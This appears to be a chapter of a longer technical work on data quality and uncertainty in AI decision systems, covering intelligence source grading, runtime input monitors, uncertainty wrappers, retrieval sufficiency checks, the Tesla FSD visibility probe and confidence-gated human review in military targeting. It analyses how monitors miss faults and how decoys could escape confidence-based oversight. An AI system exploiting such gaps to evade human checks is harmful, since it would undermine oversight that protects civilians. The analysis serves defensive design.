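Samet studied how 37 army captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course read the grades. They completed the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they were given a report's first rating and had to say what its second was likely to be. Only ten treated the letter and the number as independent, as the army manual required. The other 27 expected them to match. They also treated F, which means that the source's reliability cannot be judged, as a bad grade. When a source was rated F, they thought "improbable" information more than twice as likely as "confirmed" information.

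In another task, the captains turned each label into a probability that the report was true. Their answers ranged from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". Two readers could therefore disagree about whether a "possibly true" report was more likely to be true than false.

The captains agreed much more closely on how to rank the ratings. When Samet compared how each pair of captains ranked the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A number one step worse lowered the estimated probability about as much as a letter two steps worse. On average, the captains gave E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, about a 75% chance of being true, and gave A5 less than 40%.

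If a grader lets the source's letter grade influence the number given to the information, a reader who combines the two counts the source's record twice. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before a source reports it, the source is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), and there is no other evidence. The grader gives the source a B, then gives the claim a 2 because the source is good. A reader who treats the 2 as separate evidence of the same strength multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and concludes that the claim is 94% likely to be true, although the evidence supports only 80%.

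Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, asked small groups of analysts twice how likely reports with given grades were to be accurate. The analysts' two answers differed more for conflicting grades, such as A5 and E1, than for matching ones, such as A1 and E5, so the conflicting grades seemed to confuse them.

A larger follow-up casts doubt on that explanation. It tested 74 Canadian and British analysts, then 175 members of the public, using a different method to score the gap between a person's two answers. In this study, the analysts were least consistent on the matching grades. The earlier scoring method tended to give larger errors to answers near the middle of the scale, where conflicting grades usually fall, while the new one gives slightly larger errors to answers near the ends. It is therefore still unclear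 which grades cause the most inconsistency.

In the follow-up, the analysts rated E1 above A5 when asked how accurate a report was likely to be, but A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy the same information was. A software designer who asks users to rate "trust" will therefore collect different ratings from one who asks them to rate "accuracy", even from the same people.

All these experiments used either grades that weren't attached to real reports or reports whose truth nobody had established. They measure whether people use the code consistently, but provide little evidence of how often a B2 report turns out to be true.

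### Replacing the code, or keeping it

Samet proposed a single number, a calibrated probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. He would still keep records on each source to help decide whom to ask next, perhaps with separate ratings for different subjects, since the bread driver may be good at spotting soldiers but poor at judging where civilians are.

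A single number would remove the wide disagreement about what the words mean, and software could use it directly. But it would not show why a report is in doubt. Samet's captains gave A3 and C2 the same average probability, 74%. An A3 report comes from an excellent source but has little other support, so an analyst would naturally look for confirmation next. With a C2 report, an analyst might first check whether the reports it seems to fit all came from the same source.

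Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, keeps both judgments but starts with the information's credibility and then adjusts it for the source's reliability. This is closer to how officers think, because in experiments Icard cites, they considered credibility more important, as Samet's captains did. Icard also reports that officers using the present procedure fail to separate facts from interpretations. A grader would make the same mistake by giving the driver's two claims one grade.

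Another option is to record how the source knows. OpenCTI, a platform on which cybersecurity teams store and share threat reports, offers a scale for this. OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence* lists the labels as "witnessed", "deduced", "induced", "told" and "cannot be judged". On this scale, the presence of soldiers in the east wing is "witnessed" and the absence of civilians is at best "deduced". People would probably agree on these labels more easily than on "possibly true", though the documentation includes no test of this.

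The case for the Admiralty Code is that it is quick to use and people mostly agree on the order of its grades. As pangearesearch notes in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, an analyst can see from the two characters B2 that the source has a strong record and that the claim fits other reporting but has not been independently confirmed. The anpa1200 manual defends the notation as a prompt for review, not a mathematical value. That defence holds when a person reads the grade and then the report, but not when software converts B2 to a number and multiplies by it.

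It is probably best to keep the letter and number for human readers, add a short note on how the source got the information, and ask for an explicit probability only when a calculation needs one.

### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

The Admiralty code grades single reports, but commanders mostly read assessments that combine many of them. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for these assessments. The Director of National Intelligence first issued it in 2007, after Congress called for such standards in a 2004 law. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* lists the four standards in the 2015 version: objectivity, political independence, timeliness and good tradecraft. Tradecraft has nine parts, the first three of which require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain the uncertainty in their main judgments, and separate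 the underlying information from their own assumptions.

The Directive also separates likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which concerns the strength of the basis for that estimate. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows almost nothing about a building may also put the chance that it is a headquarters at 50%, but with low confidence, because one good photograph could change the estimate a lot. Under the Directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

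A commander needs to know both the estimated probability and the analysts' confidence in it. If the required probability is 95%, an 80% estimate is too low whatever the confidence. But if confidence is high, the analysts have already used the good evidence and waiting may not help much, whereas if it is low, another drone flight could settle the matter.

Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. An analyst who judges a claim 99% likely can have little doubt about that estimate. Suppose new evidence would either confirm the claim completely or cut the estimate to 50%. The chance of a cut can be at most 2%, because otherwise today's estimate should be below 99%. "Almost certain, with low confidence" is therefore close to a contradiction, while "60% likely, with low confidence" makes sense. Experiments have found that analysts and lay people both treat the two ideas as related, which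 is reasonable.

Britain uses a similar rating but adds more explanation. According to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, analysts consider the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. In a supporting statement, they name the specific source of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, explain how they could increase confidence. This is more useful to a commander than the word "moderate" alone, because it shows what to check next.

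The US Director's office also scores finished reports against the Directive. Two raters assess a report and agree on a score, a third checks their work, and the results go into a database (van Gelder, 2019, *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*). Using several raters is sensible because individuals often apply such standards inconsistently. But a well-documented report can still be wrong. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, compares judging analysis by whether it met the tradecraft standards, whether it was accurate and whether it made a difference to a decision, and considers none of these tests perfect.

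### How long a record stays good

A grade describes a report as it stood on the day somebody graded it. Voss notes that a photograph shows a single moment, so analysts may have to recheck the conclusions they drew from it. How soon depends on how quickly its subject changes.

Suppose a record of a site's use has a 99% chance of being right when an analyst makes it, and 3% of such sites change use each year. If a changed site never changes back, the chance that the record is still right after *t* years is

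$$r(t) = 0.99 \times 0.97^{t}$$

After ten years, this is about 73%. If the commander requires 95% and has no other evidence, the record stops being good enough when

$$t = \frac{\ln(0.95/0.99)}{\ln(0.97)} \approx 1.4 \text{ years}$$

An analyst who checks a site on March 1, 2026 should therefore mark its entry for another check before early July 2027. A yearly review would leave a small margin, because the figure after one year is 96%. A force with 10,000 such entries would have to recheck about 20 a day to keep them all above 95%.

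The review date also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier threshold example, doubling the relative harm of a mistaken strike raised the required certainty from 95% to 97.4%. At the higher threshold, the record can be used for a little over six months after a check, rather than about 16. If the required certainty is 99%, the record meets it only on the day of the check.

Rates of change differ because some things are much harder to move or convert than others. An army can leave a rented office in an afternoon, but it can't easily move a missile silo or convert it to another use. The rates below are invented to show how much this matters.

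| What the record describes | Assumed rate of change | Time to fall from 99% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | 0.5% a year | About 8 years |
| Permanent barracks | 3% a year | About 16 months |
| Rented office | 20% a year | About 10 weeks |
| Position of a mobile launcher | 50% a day | Under 90 minutes |

A single average rate of change for a whole database can hide the entries that go out of date fastest. Suppose 90% of sites change at 0.5% a year and the other 10% at 25.5% a year. The average at the start is 3%, and a review scheduled from that figure would take place after 16 months. But the share of correct records in the second group falls below 95% in about seven weeks, and after ten years it is only about 5%.

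Sites also change use more often in war. Families move into empty barracks, soldiers move into schools, and an enemy who suspects that a site is on a target list has reason to leave. The scheduled review date is therefore a deadline, and a new wall, a ceasefire or an influx of refugees should trigger a review sooner.

Analysts can estimate the real rate by rechecking a random sample. If 6 of 200 year-old entries have changed, the estimate is 3% a year, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 6.4%. At 6.4%, the review should come after about seven and a half months. Starting with this shorter interval and lengthening it as more results come in is safer.

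The new check also has to be able to detect the change. Voss points out that imagery can't show the inside of a building. A recent satellite picture of an unchanged roof shows that the building is standing, but the information about who works there should keep its old date.

### Corroboration and copies

A second source can greatly raise the probability that a target is military, but only if its errors are independent of the first source's. In the earlier example of rare targets, a detector flagged 90 military buildings and 999 civilian ones, so a flagged building had an 8.3% chance of being military.

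Suppose a second detector of the same quality is run on those 1,089 buildings, and its errors are independent of the first one's. It flags 81 of the 90 military buildings and about 10 of the 999 civilian ones, so a building flagged by both detectors has about an 89% probability of being military. If the second detector is instead a copy of the first and processes the same image, it flags all 1,089 buildings again, and the probability remains 8.3%.

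Software that wrongly treats the copy as independent will display 89% for a building whose real probability is 8.3%. With a third copy, it will display 99.9%, well over the threshold for a strike.

Most real pairs fall in between. In every row of the table except the last, the second detector is assumed to flag 90% of the military buildings the first one found. In the last row, it repeats all of the first detector's results.

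| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | Probability that a twice-flagged building is military |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 89% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% (a copy) | 8.3% |

Even a modest overlap in false alarms removes most of the benefit. Two programs that both mistake long, low warehouses for barracks might easily share 10% of their false alarms.

Human reports can be copies too. Suppose the bread driver also tells his story to a police officer and a journalist. The officer's account reaches the army through an allied service, and the journalist's article arrives through software that monitors the news. The database now has three entries with three different named sources, but all three entries come from one man's observation of a loading dock. Because the Admiralty code gives a 1 for confirmation by other sources, a hurried grader may raise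 the claim from B3 to B1, even though the two extra entries add no new evidence.

Samet asked what a grader should do when several sources confirm each other about something highly improbable. The military doctrine still gives little help, according to the book chapter *Quantitative Information Evaluation*, which criticises it for ignoring relations between sources that report the same thing.

Data fusion makes the problem harder to see. Each service that passes on the driver's story may rewrite it, so software that looks for duplicate text won't find a match. The platform may then merge the entries into one symbol on a map and count three supporting sources. A reader who opens only the symbol can't tell whether three people saw the soldiers or one did.

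When an image classifier trained on a target database's labels calls a building a barracks, an analyst may also take that as independent support for the database entry, although the classifier and the entry could be wrong for the same reason.

Gutiérrez and colleagues survey fusion as a way to improve information, but expressly exclude the quality of inputs to decision-support systems that use it. They regard that as a separate problem that would need an equally large study.

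The practical remedy is to count observations instead of reports. Every entry should have an identifier for the original sighting, image or intercept, and later versions should keep it. When the origin is unknown, the analyst should treat the report as a possible copy and give it little extra weight. Combining numerical estimates that partly depend on each other is harder and belongs with the methods for bounding uncertainty.

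Different kinds of intelligence are more likely to fail independently. In Voss's example, analysts with a blurry image ask for electronic intelligence from the same coordinates, in case a radar is transmitting there. But each kind has its own weakness. An intercepted conversation reveals at best what the speaker believes, and two officers on the phone may be repeating the same rumour. Voss cites the American assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a case where analysts trusted human sources too easily.

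### What happens to grades inside software

Before a learned system can use a report, other software usually has to convert it into fields, such as location, date and building type. The report's grade is kept only if the designers included a field for it. If the grade is in the document's heading and the program extracts only what the document says about buildings, a rumour and a confirmed sighting become identical rows in a table. A language model that summarises twenty reports can also lose the grades, unless its instructions require it to attach a grade to each claim and someone checks that it does.

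OpenCTI, a more careful design, keeps the source's reliability in its own field, with the letters A to F as the default, and users can filter out sources below a certain grade. For credibility, its designers chose a "confidence" level from 0 to 100 because they judged that most teams don't have the staff to handle both ratings. Teams that want the full code can label points on that scale to match the numbers 1 to 6 and see ratings such as B2 on their screens.

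OpenCTI attaches reliability to a report's author, which can mislead if the author only passed the information on. It therefore has a second field for the reliability of the original author, but someone has to fill it in. If the allied service that forwarded the driver's story is rated A and nobody records the driver's B, his report will look more reliable than it is.

Converting the grades to numbers can distort the meaning of F, which marks a source whose reliability is unknown. If a programmer codes A to F as 1 to 6, a model will treat an untested source as worse than one known to be unreliable, the same mistake Samet's captains made. Coding F as the midpoint of the scale treats unknown reliability as average reliability. F needs a separate code, as does a missing lactate result.

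Costa and Dezert, in *URREF Reliability versus Credibility in Information Fusion (STANAG 2511)*, describe a formal vocabulary that lets fusion systems represent reliability and credibility separately, as the NATO standard does. The vocabulary provides a way to record the grades but can't ensure that they are correct. Little is public about how military platforms such as Maven treat source grades, so it is hard to say how often the grades reach the person who approves a strike.

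Some systems calculate a credibility score themselves, for instance from how many sources agree or how often others refer to a source. No public test appears to have compared such scores with what later proved true across a large set of military reports. Copying can also raise a score that depends on the number of agreeing sources, as the bread driver's three entries would.

A developer might instead train a model to predict the grades that officers assign, but high accuracy would be very little evidence that the model grades reports well. In the field exercise that Samet describes, a program that answered B2 every time would have matched the officers on 74% of the rated reports. Even a model that matched the officers perfectly would only reproduce their habits, and officers on the intelligence course disagreed with their instructors about credibility about half the time.

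A proper test would check the score's calibration on reports independently confirmed as true or false. With 100 reports scored at about 80%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, so the test could expose a score that was badly wrong but not one that was slightly off. The reports would have to be a random sample, because analysts mostly learn the truth about those somebody thought worth following up. Until a system has passed such a test on reports like those it will grade, its credibility score can help analysts decide what to read first, but nobody should use it as the probability in a decision to strike.

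## Checking inputs while the system is running

Programmers build checks that run every time the system receives an input, because good training data and carefully graded sources can't show whether a camera lens is dirty this morning or whether a patient's blood result has arrived. It makes sense to start with the checks that take almost no time, since they can make the others unnecessary. For example, if a picture is six hours old and too out of date to use, the system doesn't need to check whether it resembles the training data.

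### Six checks, cheapest first

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Presence and format | An empty lactate field, half an image file, text where a number belongs | A default value that another program has already filled in |
| Age | A delayed camera frame, a site record overdue for review | Old information with a new date on it |
| Plausible range | A lactate of 40 typed instead of 4.0 | A wrong value that is still possible, such as 1.4 typed instead of 4.1 |
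| Sensor health | A frozen picture, a blocked lens, a failed self-test | A working sensor with a built-in bias, such as an oximeter that reads too high on darker skin |
| Agreement between sensors | A radar return from a spot where the camera shows empty road | A fault that both sensors share, or a decoy built to fool both |
| Similarity to the training data | A snowy road, for a model trained on summer images | A familiar-looking input that is false or out of date |

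The right limit for each check depends on the decision. A car at 65 mph travels about 15 metres in half a second, so a camera frame that old is already out of date, while a record of a barracks may stay accurate for a year. Programmers should measure age from when the sensor took the reading, because a stalled network can deliver an old frame with a recent arrival time.

A disagreement between two sensors can reveal a fault, but it doesn't show which sensor is faulty. A third sensor allows a majority vote, which works unless two of the three share a fault. Different kinds of sensor can also disagree when neither is faulty. For example, radar can pick up a strong echo from a harmless metal sign beside the road. Designers therefore have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

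False alarms also add up. If each of the six checks independently rejects 1% of good inputs, together they reject about 5.9%. At 30 frames a second, that is nearly two false alarms every second. Designers can require a fault to last for half a second before the system reacts, but the car travels another 15 metres in that time.

Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022), in *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, interviewed ten experts, mainly about driver-assistance systems, and found the same tension between safety and reliability. Monitors also have to be fast and light enough to run on the vehicle's computer, often without access to the model's internals. The interviews revealed no agreed measures for specifying such monitors, so each team has to choose its own.

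### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Measuring similarity to the training data is the hardest of the six checks, and engineers have three main ways to do it.

The monitor that needs the least computation uses the model's output scores. An image classifier usually converts its final totals into a score for each category, scaled so that the scores add up to 1. If the scores are 0.40 for a tank, 0.35 for a truck and 0.25 for a bus, no category stands out, and the monitor flags the image. But the scores add up to 1 even when the object belongs to none of the categories, and a strange input can produce one very high score.

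Another method uses the list of numbers that each layer of the network produces from an image. Images that the network treats as similar get similar lists. Engineers store the lists for the training images and measure how far a new image's list is from the nearest ones. They might flag an image if this distance is greater than it is for 99% of familiar images. The method requires access to the network's internal values, which a supplier may not provide. It also depends on what the network learned to represent, so a network trained only to tell vehicles apart may give a tractor almost the same list as a truck.

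The third method is to train several models, for example from different random starting points, and flag inputs on which they disagree. Five models need about five times the computation of one. The models learned from the same examples, so they can all make the same mistake.

If a lactate of 4.0 is typed as 40, the sepsis score is almost exactly 1, so a monitor that looks for uncertain scores does not flag it. Five versions of the model with lactate weights between 0.7 and 0.9 would also all give almost exactly 1, so comparing their scores would not reveal the error either. Only the distance method flags the patient, because no one in the training data had a lactate near 40. If the software silently fills in a missing lactate with 1, all three methods pass it, because 1 is an ordinary value.

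If a former barracks now houses a school but still looks just like the barracks in the training images, a better detector won't catch the change. Someone has to check the age of the record or find another source.

Monitors can also miss subtle shifts that matter. Suppose engineers set a distance monitor to flag 1% of familiar images, and the distances follow a bell curve. If thick fog raises the typical distance by four standard deviations, the monitor flags about 95% of foggy images. If thin haze raises it by one standard deviation, the monitor flags only about 9% of hazy images, although haze may still hide a distant pedestrian.

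Averaging over 25 images from different places helps, because the same one-deviation shift would then trigger an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate more than 99% of the time. A maintenance team could therefore learn within a day that a fleet is working in unfamiliar conditions, but the driver who meets the haze first gets little warning. The size of the shift matters too, so a detector's test results depend heavily on how unfamiliar the test images were. Telling street scenes from handwritten digits is easy, and success at it is almost no evidence that a detector will notice haze.

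Sahu and Carlan treat such a monitor as the last filter for conditions that testing did not cover. They suggest measuring the remaining risk by the share of inputs that pass the monitor but still make the model fail. If a model fails on 1% of inputs and the monitor stops 80% of those, 0.2% of inputs still cause an undetected failure. Measuring this requires finding out later what the inputs actually showed, which is feasible for stop signs but much harder for buildings in enemy territory.

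### The uncertainty wrapper

The checks described so far give a yes or a no. The uncertainty wrapper, developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, instead estimates how likely the model's current output is to be wrong. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes the three sources of uncertainty it is based on. Model fit is the error that remains even with good inputs. Input quality, which Kläs calls data quality, covers the extra error from poor conditions such as rain on the lens. Scope compliance concerns whether the model is being used in a setting its developers trained and tested it for.

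The wrapper is separate software around the model. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) explain how it works in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. Developers choose quality factors that people can understand, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens or distance, and a way to measure each one. For rain, this can be a rain sensor or a small network trained to recognise rain in images. The developers then run the model on labelled examples and record, for each one, the quality factors and whether the output was right.

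An algorithm uses these records to build a decision tree, a series of questions such as whether it is raining hard and whether the pedestrian is more than 15 metres away. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, a group of cases with a similar error rate. That rate includes the model's ordinary error and any error added by poor conditions.

The developers next take fresh data that represent the intended use and count the errors at each leaf. They don't use the observed rate directly, because it could be low by luck. They use an upper bound that holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.99%. For a leaf with no errors in n independent cases, the calculation is the same as for a clean test record:

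$$(1-u)^n = 0.0001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \approx \frac{9.2}{n}$$

A leaf with 20 errors in 1,000 cases has an observed error rate of 2% but an upper bound of about 4.2%. With 2,000 errors in 100,000 cases, the observed rate is the same but the upper bound is only about 2.2%. The estimate is therefore more cautious for rare conditions, which have fewer cases.

Another part of the wrapper estimates s, the probability that the model is outside its intended scope. For a system that reads German road signs, it might compare the car's GPS position with the country's borders. The wrapper then combines s with the leaf's bound u. Gerber and colleagues give no formula for this step, but a cautious one follows from basic probability if every output outside the scope counts as wrong:

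$$P(\text{wrong}) \le 1 - (1-u)(1-s)$$

If u is 4.2% and s is 10%, the combined bound is about 13.8%. If the car is certainly outside Germany, s and the bound are both 100%, so the system should withhold its output even if the picture is clear.

Gerber and colleagues tested the input-quality part on pedestrian detection. They used a driving simulator to generate about two million images of pedestrians up to 25 metres away, then ran a standard image detector, YOLOv3, on them. They built the decision tree from about 1.2 million of the cases, with the weather varied evenly. They used another 400,000 to set the bounds and 400,000 for the final test, with weather sampled from ten years of real observations.

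The estimates were evaluated with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. Assigning every image the average error rate would have scored 0.203, while the decision tree scored 0.122, about 40% lower. The tree's estimates were also close to the observed error rates, and almost all of the remaining difference came from overestimating the chance of error.

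A weakness of the tree is that its error estimates jump, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 metres can get very different ones. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods, and only a random forest (an average of many trees) had a slightly better score, 0.119. They report that all five were much less reliable and more overconfident than the single tree. Part of that difference probably comes from how they measured reliability, because if nearly every image gets its own estimate, there is no group of images with the same estimate whose error rate could confirm it. The overall scores are a fairer comparison, and they give little reason to abandon the single tree, which is much easier to inspect.

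The result is encouraging, but a real car would probably do worse. The simulator supplied the exact weather, each pedestrian's distance and how much of the pedestrian was hidden. A real car would have no distance measurement for a pedestrian it had failed to detect. Many images also came from the same simulated sequences, so the totals overstate the number of independent cases, and the true bounds should be wider.

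The scope part is easy to neglect. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), a later application to blood samples, omits it because all the samples came from the intended use. That is reasonable in a study, but a hospital could send the system a child's sample when the calibration data came from adults, and the wrapper would not raise its uncertainty estimate. The paper suggests age, gender and the usual range of measurements as scope checks.

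### Sufficient context for language models

For a language model that receives a question and a set of documents, the equivalent check is whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question, since range limits and lens sensors are little use there. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Sufficient Context* for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question.

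Under this definition, context is sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the text places him in Paris, the context is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. Adding a sentence about his train ride from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient, because it indicates that he lives in the French Paris.

The researchers labelled 115 difficult cases by hand as sufficient or insufficient, then tested whether a language model could make the same judgement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched the human labels in 93% of cases. Its reported scores imply that it wrongly passed about 4 of the 52 insufficient cases and wrongly rejected about 4 of the 63 sufficient ones.

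They also recorded how five models answered the labelled questions.

| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient context | Wrong answers, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

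Only 52 cases had insufficient information, so each of those percentages could easily be off by 10 points or more, and all the models date from 2024. But the pattern fits the failures of newer models on incomplete medical and military information.

Documents that don't contain the answer may even make a model answer wrongly more often. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a later account of the work, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The comparison overstates the effect somewhat, because the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search didn't find sufficient documents, and these were probably harder.

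Models sometimes answer correctly from what they learned in training even when the context is insufficient, so refusing to answer in every such case would be too strict. Joren and colleagues instead used the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to predict wrong answers, and withheld answers whose predicted risk of being wrong was above a chosen level. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10%. They also tried to train a small Mistral model to abstain by replacing some of the answers in its training data with "I don't know", but it then declined fewer questions on one test than before (2.2% instead of 11.8%) and gave more wrong answers.

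More recent systems use the check to decide whether to keep searching. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of a doctor asking about a patient's discharge medications, diet and allergic reactions. The search finds the first two, a checking program detects that nothing covers allergies, and another program searches again for words such as "rashes". On 824 questions that required several steps, with three irrelevant document collections mixed in, the system answered 90.1% correctly. Google was testing its own product, and it doesn't separate the benefit of the sufficiency check from that of the better searching. It also matters whether the other 9.9% were wrong answers or statements that the information was missing, because a wrong answer about an allergy is much worse than saying that the records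 don't mention one.

The most important limit for safety is that Joren and colleagues deliberately define context as sufficient even if the answer it contains is false. For example, a ten-year-old database entry that calls a building a barracks is sufficient context for the question "What is this building?" The check detects missing information, so someone still has to check how old the available information is and where it came from.

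### What to do when a check fails

When an input fails a check, the system can seek more data, fall back on a simpler method, withhold its answer or hand the decision to a person. The designers should choose the response for each check in advance, because there may be no time to decide then.

Seeking more data is usually best if the missing item can be obtained and the delay does little harm. If a patient's lactate result is missing, the software can prompt a nurse to order the test. Other systems can repeat a document search or request another drone flight. The software needs a time limit so that a test lost in the laboratory doesn't delay treatment indefinitely.

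A fallback has to work without the failed input. A hospital could keep a second sepsis model trained and tested without lactate. A car could slow down, increase its distance from the vehicle ahead or stop. An emergency braking system that uses the same blinded camera is not a fallback.

If the system withholds its answer, it should show that it has done so and why, for example with the message "No score: lactate missing". Otherwise, users can mistake a blank field on a hospital screen for a low risk, or assume that a building with no symbol on a map has been checked and found harmless.

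Handing over to a person works only if that person has enough time and can get information that the system lacks. A driver who looks up from a phone two seconds before a collision has too little time to be a good backup. An analyst who has only the same blurred image as the software may do no better. The number of referred cases also matters. If a system refers 5% of 10,000 inputs a day and each takes six minutes to review, the reviews take 50 hours a day.

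### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

All of these responses depend on the system detecting that it has a problem. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) fails to do so. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. It monitors the road using only cameras. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

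NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

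Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. The company's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, so even an improved monitor can miss most of the cases that matter.

A camera blinded by glare and a camera facing an empty road can lead to the same output, "no vehicle ahead". A system with only cameras has to use the images themselves to check whether they are good enough. Radar would provide a separate check because sun glare doesn't affect it, but designers would then have to resolve conflicts between the radar and camera data.

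Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the distance driven in similar conditions, and there is no count of the times the software detected a poor view and warned the driver in time. However, NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

In March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall, and the case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July, NHTSA demanded more information from Tesla in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency still appeared to be investigating in early December 2026 and had apparently not secured a recall.

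The letter is a useful model for anyone assessing such a system. NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it hands over control. The agency also asks which conditions the software can't recognise at all, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

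These delays add up. Suppose the software takes two seconds to recognise glare and one second to issue an alert, and the driver takes two more to react. At 65 mph the car travels about 145 metres in those five seconds. If a stopped truck is 100 metres ahead when the glare begins, the car will hit it before the driver brakes, even though every part of the warning system worked.

### Letting confidence decide what people verify

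Some military planners want to use a model's confidence to decide how much checking a target gets. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, at the US Army War College, argue for this in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They expect a war between major powers to produce thousands of targets a day, many of them mobile and dangerous. If analysts had to re-inspect every detection, some targets would move away or open fire while waiting for review. They therefore want people to concentrate on the detections that most need human attention.

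Their proposed controller takes two numbers from 0 to 100, the model's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk. Each number can belong partly to two categories, so a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 as half "low" and half "moderate". That activates four rules, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule assigns a level of human involvement, from 0 for the minimum to 1 for the maximum, and the controller averages them. A person always makes the final decision to strike. If the average is below 0.25, software carries out every step before that decision. If it is above 0.75, a person must verify the output of every step. In between, a person checks the detection and the risk assessment only if they miss strict thresholds.

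The smooth categories prevent a tiny change in confidence from causing a sudden change in oversight, but they don't make the confidence figure more accurate. Lowrance and colleagues treat the classifier's scores as probabilities, which is justified only if someone has checked their calibration in similar conditions. They acknowledge that classifiers are likely to make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, and leave experiments to future work.

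Suppose a detector produces 1,000 detections, 900 of them with high confidence, and 98% of those 900 are correct. If the controller sends analysts only the other 100, they have 90% less to verify, but 18 false detections go unchecked. If the enemy then sets out 100 decoys that the detector also scores highly, none of them are verified, and 118 of the 1,000 unchecked detections are false, or 11.8% instead of 2%. The scores don't reveal this increase, and analysts don't see the decoys because the controller sends them only low-confidence detections.

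A high confidence score also can't rule out errors that lie outside the image. A detector may correctly match a building's shape to a barracks, but its score doesn't measure whether soldiers still live there. An analyst might have found out by checking the date on the target file or a recent picture of children in the yard, but the controller would skip that step. A target that the detector misses has no detection score to trigger a check, so Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts also spot-check raw images.

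The final human decision provides some protection, but less than it seems to. If ten officers share 2,000 targets over a 12-hour day, each has about three and a half minutes per target. If they see only the software's detection, choice of weapon and estimate of civilian harm, they would be reviewing conclusions that nobody has compared with another source. The ICRC's view that a single software output is probably not enough to establish a military objective applies here too.

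The commander's risk setting also combines risk to troops with risk to civilians. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun may reasonably accept more danger to them from a mistaken strike nearby, but how much danger to accept for civilians is a separate judgement. If one setting controls both, raising it to accept more risk to the troops also reduces the checks that protect civilians.

A safer version would add checks when confidence was low, but would not remove them because of high confidence alone. A detection would skip an intermediate check only if the input checks had passed, the supporting records were recent enough, and calibration tests had included similar conditions. Analysts would also verify a random sample of the high-confidence detections against a source the detector had not used. In the decoy example, a sample of 100 would contain about 12 false detections instead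 of the expected 2, so the force would soon know that the scores overstated the detector's accuracy.

Even then, skipping checks is easiest to justify for armoured vehicles in open country, where delay is harmful and few civilians are at risk. For schools, homes and other buildings that civilians normally use, a person should verify the current use every time, whatever the score.

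## Bounding the effect of uncertain inputs on the output

Some inputs will still be missing or doubtful after every check has run. The next step is to find out whether they could change the decision.

Methods for bounding the effect of uncertain inputs differ in how much they assume. The least demanding requires only a range for each unknown value, while the most demanding requires a model of why the value is missing. It makes sense to start with the methods that assume least, because their conclusions are harder to dispute.

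### Ranges for missing inputs

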